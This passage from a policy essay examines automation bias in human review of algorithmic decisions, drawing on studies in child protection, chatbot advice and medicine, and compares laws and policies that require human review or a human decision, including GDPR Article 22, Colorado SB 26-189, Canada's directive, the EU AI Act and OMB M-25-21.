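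Defaulting to human decision-making is open to the same objection as Amsterdam's return to its caseworkers, because the existing process does not have to pass the test that a new one must. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm need not mean leaving the existing process unchanged. A small council might also object that it cannot afford two rounds of experiments for each product it buys. Several councils could share the laboratory work, but each would still have to monitor its own staff, because people's responses to the same tool depend on local conditions.

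### A field trial in child protection

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were already more accurate than the AI. These results support Green's general suspicion but also suggest where to look for exceptions.

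*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most important exception so far, a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county's child-protection service. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny County's. They did not have to look at it, but did in at least 73% of decisions.

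Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not simply investigate the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation and recent changes at home. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant.

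Grimon and Mills calculate that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This finding is less certain because they had to estimate the algorithm's results, since letting it decide was legally and practically impossible. The trial is still the strongest evidence against Green's claim that people cannot use algorithms well. It is weaker evidence against his policy, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. The tool also predicted harm well, so the trial cannot show that the same teams would have caught the errors of a bad one.

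The teams had advantages that a lone reviewer often lacks, including facts the algorithm did not use and colleagues to argue with. They also made the decision themselves, using the score as one item among many, whereas a reviewer starts from an answer that others will treat as settled unless the reviewer objects.

### Advice from language models

A chatbot's advice may be more persuasive than a number because it comes in fluent sentences. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* treats this as a reason to expect more automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

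People follow bad advice from chatbots. *Thinking Fast Slow and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, but did not know that the researchers had programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

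At those rates, a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time. An agency could therefore truthfully report that its staff make better decisions with AI, even though they do worse than before on the cases the AI gets wrong. Average accuracy measures whether the advice is useful, but it is poor evidence of whether staff catch the AI's mistakes.

The later experiments tested ways of changing this. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that reliance remained strong under a 30-second limit. When people earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right, they rejected faulty advice 42% of the time instead of 20%. That is a big improvement, but they still failed to reject most of the faulty advice. Benefits reviewers have more at stake than people solving puzzles and know their subject,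 but they seldom learn whether they were right.

*AI Consilium* describes mixed results from trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a second trial, doctors with access to it made better treatment decisions but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

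Two other medical experiments show how much the measured harm varies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations and more accurate in a larger share.

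The second figure is reassuring about that system, but it is hard to tell from it how often users follow the system's errors. If software errs in 2% of cases and doctors follow 30% of those errors, its advice does harm in 0.6% of cases. The result is the same if the software errs in 30% of cases and doctors follow 2% of those errors.

The most relevant study for office work is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court gives a default judgment against someone who has not responded to a claim, so nobody is there to point out mistakes. An audit of 188 California debt cases that ended in default judgments found that 32% had defects requiring amendment and 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have given judgment. In a simulated court, an assistant that quoted the relevant page of the case file made reviewers 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster. The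 quotations probably helped because reviewers could check them in seconds.

### Staffing the review

Suppose an agency refers 1,000 cases a month to human review, and a proper review takes 30 minutes, including a telephone call to the claimant. The agency needs 500 hours of reviewer time a month. Its two reviewers have 120 hours each, so they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each case. If the call takes most of the half hour, they will have to skip it.

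With the error rates from the earlier worked example (22% from an incomplete record alone, 8% after further enquiries), the agency has four choices.

| What the agency does | Full reviews a month | Wrong decisions a month | Cases waiting after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 in 14.4 minutes each, without calls | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| Reviews 480 fully and lets the machine decide 520 | 480 | 153 | 0 |
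| Insists on a full review for all, with two reviewers | 480 | 38 | 3,120 |
| Hires three more reviewers | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |

The first choice lets the agency say that a person reviews every case, but it corrects nothing. The second is much better, especially if the 480 are the people with the most to lose, but the agency has to admit that the other decisions are automated.

The third looks the most principled and has the fewest errors, because it decides the fewest cases. The queue grows by 520 a month, so someone who joins it after six months will wait another six and a half. Claimants with complete records get an automated decision the same day. The people in the queue have irregular work, foreign documents or no smartphone, and they are likely to have the least money while they wait. The human alternative has become a slower service for those who need it most. Some will give up, and the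 shorter queue may be mistaken for progress.

A backlog also lasts longer than the staff shortage that caused it. If the agency hires three more reviewers after six months, all five reviewers together can complete 1,200 reviews a month. That is only 200 more than arrive, so they will need nearly 16 months to clear the queue. Until then, the agency should keep paying people whose benefits are under review.

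Software can help, but not enough for this agency. If an assistant cut review time by a quarter, as in the simulated court, two reviewers could complete 640 cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of America's food-assistance programme, assumes that a reviewer needs only five minutes for each possible error that AI flags, and corrects 80% of the real ones. At that speed, 1,000 cases would take 83 hours. Five minutes may be enough to compare a typed figure with a payslip, but probably not to establish who lives in a household.

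The time saved may also be on the easy part of the job. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards its goals, but they missed developments that take social-work training to recognise, and this was where staff most wanted support.

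### Telling real review from a formality

The override rate, the share of results that reviewers change, doesn't show whether their changes improve decisions, although agencies often cite it as evidence that people are in charge. Suppose the machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and two reviewers each override 100 results, a rate of 10%. The first corrects 90 errors and spoils 10 good decisions, which leaves 20 errors. The second chooses results at random, so about 10 overrides correct errors and 90 spoil good decisions, leaving about 180 errors.

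Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They overrode it in nearly half their decisions, which looks like independent judgment, but still did not prevent discrimination. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that the reviewers are inattentive or that the software is good. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine is really deciding, and Green points out that this encourages overrides without improving them.

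Seeding errors is a more direct test. The agency puts cases with known wrong results into the queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and makes sure none of them affects a real claimant. It should also add difficult cases with correct results, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Fifty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

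Seeding errors to test reviewers works only where someone knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what an unbiased outcome is, for example in hiring, which makes it hard to show that a machine unduly influenced the reviewer. An agency can still test reviewers on facts, such as whether they notice that the software has counted the wrong person's wages.

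Another method is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* did this for 560 assessments. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of them, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 correct judgements. Their final answers alone would not have revealed that the switches introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Recording a decision first can also improve the result, according to research that Green cites. It takes longer, so a busy office might do it for a random tenth of its cases.

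Reversal rates by group can show that a reviewer is generous to some people and strict with others, as Kentucky's judges were. But if reviewers reverse 30% of refusals for citizens and 10% for foreigners, they may be prejudiced, or the software may have made fewer mistakes about foreigners. To find out, the agency has to investigate a random sample of refusals from each group and compare what share the reviewers should have reversed.

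Time per case is the easiest measure to collect and to fake. If a file takes four minutes to read and half the reviews end within one, reviewers are not reading those files in full. But once managers set a four-minute minimum, reviewers can leave the file open while they do something else. It is more useful to compare how long each reviewer spends on ordinary cases and on cases with deliberately planted errors, because someone who is really checking will usually slow down when the facts do not fit.

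Reviewers should see their own results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Feedback was also part of what made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more bad advice. But if managers use the same data to discipline reviewers who wrongly disagree with the machine, reviewers will learn that agreeing is safer.

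## Laws and policies that require a human decision

Laws on automated decisions usually apply when, for example, no person took part in the decision, the person affected makes a request, or the outcome is serious. Few depend on whether a person would decide better than the software, which is harder to establish. Each of these conditions leaves some people unprotected.

Suppose hiring software reads an applicant's foreign diploma as a blank field and ranks her near the bottom. A manager glances at the ranking and rejects her without opening her application. Her rights depend heavily on where she applied.

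### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

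Governments will usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Article 22 is weaker here because it requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list human intervention among them. A recital does list it, but recitals explain the law and are not binding. Germany lets software issue an official decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. This is sensible for parking fines, but it does not protect a claimant whose income record is wrong, because applying a rule without discretion to wrong facts gives a wrong result.

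The word "solely" creates a more obvious gap, which the Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score whose formula it did not know.

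The judgment does not define how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the rule to apply. It also puts the duty on a company that may be able to correct a score but cannot grant a loan. Even so, it helps the job applicant if her employer bought the ranking from a supplier and normally follows it. A 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also helps her. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

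A rule against solely automated decisions can miss many decisions that are later reversed. In Michigan, the agency reversed almost 10,000 fraud findings that its investigators had handled. Such a rule would not have covered those findings if the investigators' work had counted as meaningful involvement.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. A bank with enough staff to assess every loan application could then automate all of these decisions, and would have to involve a person only when an applicant asked for one.

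The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted the first change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's apparent removal from an early Council draft. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), by April the presidency's text kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But the presidency kept the substance of the second change and moved it into a recital. Courts would probably use that recital to interpret "necessary", so companies might gain much of what the Commission had offered them.

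The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) does not mention Article 22, so the wording of the April draft may not have survived. Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Members still have to settle their amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those to the privacy parts of the package for its *Ranking* (2026). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

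### The British and Californian versions

The UK has already gone further than the EU in allowing automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, in force since February 2026. An organisation can now generally make significant decisions by automation alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A disability benefit claim decided on medical records therefore has more protection than a Child Benefit claim decided on travel records.

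A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The act does not list what a reviewer must do, but it requires considering how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make further rules. Whether involvement is meaningful therefore depends largely on the Information Commissioner's tests of authority, discretion and competence. The decision about the job applicant would probably count as solely automated, because her manager did the same as the manager in the Commissioner's case study, whose rejections the Commissioner considers solely automated.

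The British safeguards can come after the harm. If HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit had counted as automated decisions, Maria could have demanded that a person look at her case, but HMRC could still have stopped her payments first.

California's SB 947 applies a similar trigger to discipline and dismissal at work from July 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to examine other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work, whenever an employer relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Requiring other evidence is a better test than only requiring a person to be involved, because a manager who sees only a productivity score cannot tell that a worker was slow because her scanner was broken. An employer can also collect this evidence before a dismissal, when it can still keep the worker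 from losing income.

### California's opt-out

California's privacy regulator has rules for companies that use automated decision-making technology in lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Companies must notify people in advance and, in principle, let them opt out, which gives people a human alternative from the start. Those already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

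The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a company needs a person who does three things:

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
- analyses that output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The manager who glanced at the ranking fails the second test. A manager who spent ten minutes on the application would pass all three tests. The applicant would then have no right to opt out, even if the manager had followed the ranking out of automation bias.

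A company can also avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The appeal has to be easy to use, and the reviewer must consider what the applicant sends. This exception lets the company substitute human review for a human alternative, which can leave most wrongful denials uncorrected, as the earlier example of complaints showed.

Under a further exception for hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess how well applicants would perform, and the system works as intended without unlawful discrimination. The applicant with the foreign diploma may therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Her best argument would be that the system did not work as intended because it read her diploma as a blank, but she would first have to find out about the error.

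The regulations apply to businesses above certain thresholds and not to government agencies, so they would not help a Californian who was denied food aid through a state's automated system.

### Colorado's right to meaningful human review

Colorado's law covers more systems but gives people less protection before the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers any automated output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The job applicant is therefore protected even if the manager read her whole application, as long as the ranking influenced him.

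The employer must give notice that it uses an automated decision system. If the outcome is adverse, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the affected person's rights. That person can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision.

The legislature defined "meaningful human review" in more detail than most. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision and must:

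- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The reviewer would have to look at the diploma, not just the faulty record, because of the demand for primary evidence. But the word "available" could let an employer confine the review to documents it already has, so the reviewer might never call the one person who knows what is missing. The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to enforce, since a reviewer can agree with a system after careful thought or after none. An enforcer would need something like seeded errors to tell the difference.

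The right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could have the blank field filled in but could not demand a higher ranking. This limit is reasonable if the employer then reruns the ranking, because otherwise the correction would not affect her result.

A larger limit is that Colorado requires companies to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which encourages them to count only their own losses. (The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), leaves this qualification out.) If a landlord's software turns down 50 applicants for one flat and each review would cost $20, the landlord might call the $1,000 total commercially unreasonable. A family wrongly left without a home could lose far more, but its loss is not a commercial cost to the landlord.

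Colorado's law excludes fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification, from its definition of a consequential decision, at least where law requires such controls. Unemployment claimants in the state who lacked a smartphone for the identity check might therefore still have no right to a reviewer. It is also unclear how far the law's duties apply to state agencies, because it lists public benefits among the covered decisions but places the duties on a "person doing business in Colorado". Most health-care organisations, and many insurers that already follow other state rules, are exempt from most of the requirements.

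Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, a company can normally avoid a case by fixing the violation within 60 days of a warning, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week, to cover every employer, landlord and lender in the state.

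### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

Reports that a court has blocked the Colorado law need some care, because the lawsuit concerned the state's earlier and stricter AI law of 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge approved an order on 27 April that both sides had requested. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

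Under the order, xAI can wait to seek an injunction until the state has adopted final rules for the 2024 law or a replacement. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as currently suspended, but the attorney general's promise, as Mondaq describes it, mentions only the 2024 law. It does not clearly protect a company that breaks the new law in January 2027. The new rules could, however, prompt xAI's next request to the court.

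The attorney general's draft rules keep the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that officials have offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. He wants duties such as human review to start at least twelve months after the final rules, or to be phased in. Companies do need time to train reviewers. But a rejected applicant cannot sue under the act herself, so a promise of lenient enforcement has much the same effect on her as a later start date.

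### Rejected ballot signatures

American election officials have for years used a simpler rule that requires human review before an adverse decision. In Colorado, a machine may accept the signature on a postal ballot but cannot reject it. If the machine finds no match, an election judge compares the signatures. If that judge also sees no match, two more judges from different parties compare them, and can reject the ballot only if both agree. The county then writes to the voter, who has until eight days after the election to confirm that the ballot is hers.

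This procedure writes into law the earlier idea that machines may approve but only people may refuse. Unlike Colorado's new act, it requires officials to contact every affected voter, and voters do not have to persuade anyone that a review would be commercially reasonable. The two-party requirement addresses the risk, particular to elections, that a reviewer might favor one group of voters.

Procedures vary in other states, and some have none. The model also suits ballots unusually well, because officials need to ask only one question, the voter nearly always knows the answer, and the work has a fixed deadline. A reviewer of a disability claim may need weeks to gather medical evidence, and asking the claimant whether she is disabled would settle little.

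### The level of the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision when the possible harm is serious enough. It applies to federal departments, including when their software only supports a decision. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Effects at Level I are slight and easily reversed, while those at Level IV are irreversible. The requirement for a human decision applies at Levels III and IV, and software may decide alone at the lower two levels.

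Oddly, mitigation can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. That requirement applies at Level III, which starts just above 50% of the available risk points. If a department earns at least 80% of the separate points for mitigation, for example by consulting experts and documenting its data checks, it can reduce its risk score by 15%. A system that scores 58% would then fall to about 49%, which is Level II.

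Better data checks can make errors less likely, so some relaxation of the requirement for a human decision makes sense. But they do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse. If the requirement exists because nobody could undo the harm, the department's paperwork should not remove it.

High stakes alone do not justify a human decision under the cost rule, so Canada's directive is easier to defend where a decision involves discretion or competing values. Its other requirements are useful whether or not a person is the better judge. Departments must check that their data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and must have a backup plan for higher-impact systems in case the software is unavailable.

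The EU's AI Act also sets its rules according to the stakes, but it requires human oversight rather than a human decision. The uses it classes as high-risk include recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and eligibility for public benefits. A supplier must design a system for these uses so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support to do this. An employer could meet these requirements by having one trained person supervise thousands of rankings without ever looking at the foreign diploma.

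The act is stricter about identifying people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work if it would be disproportionate. The requirement resembles Colorado's treatment of signatures, but the possible exemption covers some uses in which a false match could deprive someone of liberty.

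None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but by April the Council and Parliament had both backed fixed later dates, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The AI part of the Omnibus followed in June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the job applicant in Europe has to rely mainly on Article 22.

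### Failure to meet conditions

A policy can also require an agency to stop using a system that has not met certain standards. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set this requirement for "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services.

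For these uses, an agency must at least test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a route to human review and appeal where appropriate, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements.

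Stopping use is a withdrawal, so it protects people who never complain. This also brings M-25-21 closer than the other rules to Green's proposal that an agency should have to prove that its arrangements work. An honest test would probably have stopped a Robodebt-style calculation before anyone received a demand for repayment.

The weakness is that agencies largely judge themselves. An agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI there, can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers need written reasons and yearly reassessment, and the agency must report them and publish a summary. These are real checks, but a summary is of little use to a claimant harmed under a waiver. Small pilots can also be exempt, although Amsterdam's experience suggests that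 agencies learn most about a system's faults during pilots.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum that asked agencies to let people opt out of certain AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable, much as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended. The new memorandum keeps human review but drops the opt-out. It binds only federal agencies, whereas states run most of the unemployment, Medicaid and food-aid systems in which Americans have faced faulty automated decisions.

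### Internal protocols

Institutions can set their own rules before a law requires them. One example is the Santander AI Lab's five-gate protocol of 2026, though its scoring relies on weights that are still untested.

Suppose a lender rates each type of decision from 0 to 1 for severity of harm, doubt about the data and difficulty of reversal. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and sends any decision that scores above 0.5 to a person. Refusing a small business loan gets ratings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

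| Weights for severity, data and reversal | Calculation | Score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.04 | 0.55 | A person |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.08 | 0.46 | The software |

Both sets of weights look reasonable, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is better. The lender would have to investigate a sample of refusals to find out where a person made fewer mistakes. Another drawback of adding the ratings together is that an easily reversed decision can make up for very bad data. Separate gates avoid this if a decision has to pass all of them.

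A humanitarian laboratory allows its system to put cases in a queue but not to reject anyone. The rule needs no weights, staff can understand it at once, and an auditor can check it by looking for rejections that no person made. It works if someone eventually reviews every case in the queue. If the money runs out first, the software has in effect refused everyone still waiting, as Jordan's poverty ranking does. The rule therefore needs a deadline by which a person must examine every case, or at least a human check of everyone below the funding cutoff.

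### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | What the human must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by automation alone | The organisation, or a score supplier whose score others rely on heavily | Intervene on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Contest the decision, complain to a regulator or seek compensation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation | Intervene on request | Information, a chance to respond and a right to contest |
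| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal by software alone | The employer | Take a real part in the decision | A decision that does not rest on software alone |
| California privacy rules | An opt-out request, if software replaces the human decision | Companies above certain thresholds | Decide without the system, or hear an appeal with power to overturn | Opt-out or appeal, but possibly neither in hiring |
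| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | A request after an adverse outcome that a system influenced | The company using the system | Consider primary evidence without defaulting to the output | Data correction, and review if commercially reasonable |
| Colorado ballot signatures | A signature that the machine cannot match | Election officials | Compare signatures, agree on any rejection and contact the voter | The voter confirms her ballot and it counts |
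| Canada's directive | Impact Level III or IV | Federal departments | Make the final decision | The existing routes of appeal |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A high-risk use | The supplier and the organisation using the system | Monitor the system, with power to override or stop it | An explanation, but no right to a human decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A high-impact use that fails minimum practices | Federal agencies | Oversee the system and review decisions where appropriate | Human appeal, and an end to the use unless waived |
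| Internal scoring protocol | A score above the institution's own limit | The institution | Take over the decision | None in law |
| The humanitarian laboratory's rule | A possible rejection | Laboratory staff | Make every rejection | A place in the queue until a person decides |

Of the public rules, only Colorado's ballot procedure requires both that a person look at every adverse result and that the institution contact whoever is affected. Canada requires a human decision but not contact with the affected person, and most of the other rules leave it to the individual to ask for human review.

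### What the rules do about data, infrastructure and public understanding

None of these laws entitles a person to a human decision just because the data are poor. Article 22, the British act and Canada's levels apply in the same way whether or not a record is accurate, although European and British privacy law separately gives people a right to correct their data. Colorado's law deals with bad records most directly for individuals, through data correction and a duty to consider primary evidence, but only after an adverse outcome. M-25-21 and Canada's directive can catch defects earlier, through testing and data checks. They are also better suited to a bad proxy or an averaging rule, which a claimant cannot fix by correcting her own record.

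These laws and policies give infrastructure the least attention. Canada's backup plans are useful, and M-25-21 calls for a fail-safe where practicable, which helps if an agency treats a dead connection as the system's failure rather than the claimant's. The opt-outs and appeals are mostly designed for claimants who have received a decision, so they do little for someone who cannot load the application page and may never see the notice that explains how to reach a person. The narrower guarantees described earlier, such as India's exceptions for failed fingerprint checks, fit this problem better than any of the general laws on automated decisions.

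Rules on notice address the public's lack of understanding. Colorado's 30-day explanation is the strongest for an individual because it is tied to a particular refusal and must describe the system's role. A general notice on a website is enough for Colorado's advance warning, but it will reach only about as many people as a privacy policy does. M-25-21 is the only public rule in the table that makes public feedback a condition of use, but the agency decides what to do with that feedback.

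The remaining triggers depend on the stakes of the decision or on the absence of a person, and in practice the two often go together. They are easier to administer than a test of data quality, because a department can establish that a decision affects someone's income without checking any records. But they can require a human decision where it adds nothing, and fail to require one where a telephone call would have corrected the mistake. The job applicant's manager, for example, could satisfy several of these laws by reviewing the application again without finding out what belonged in the blank field.
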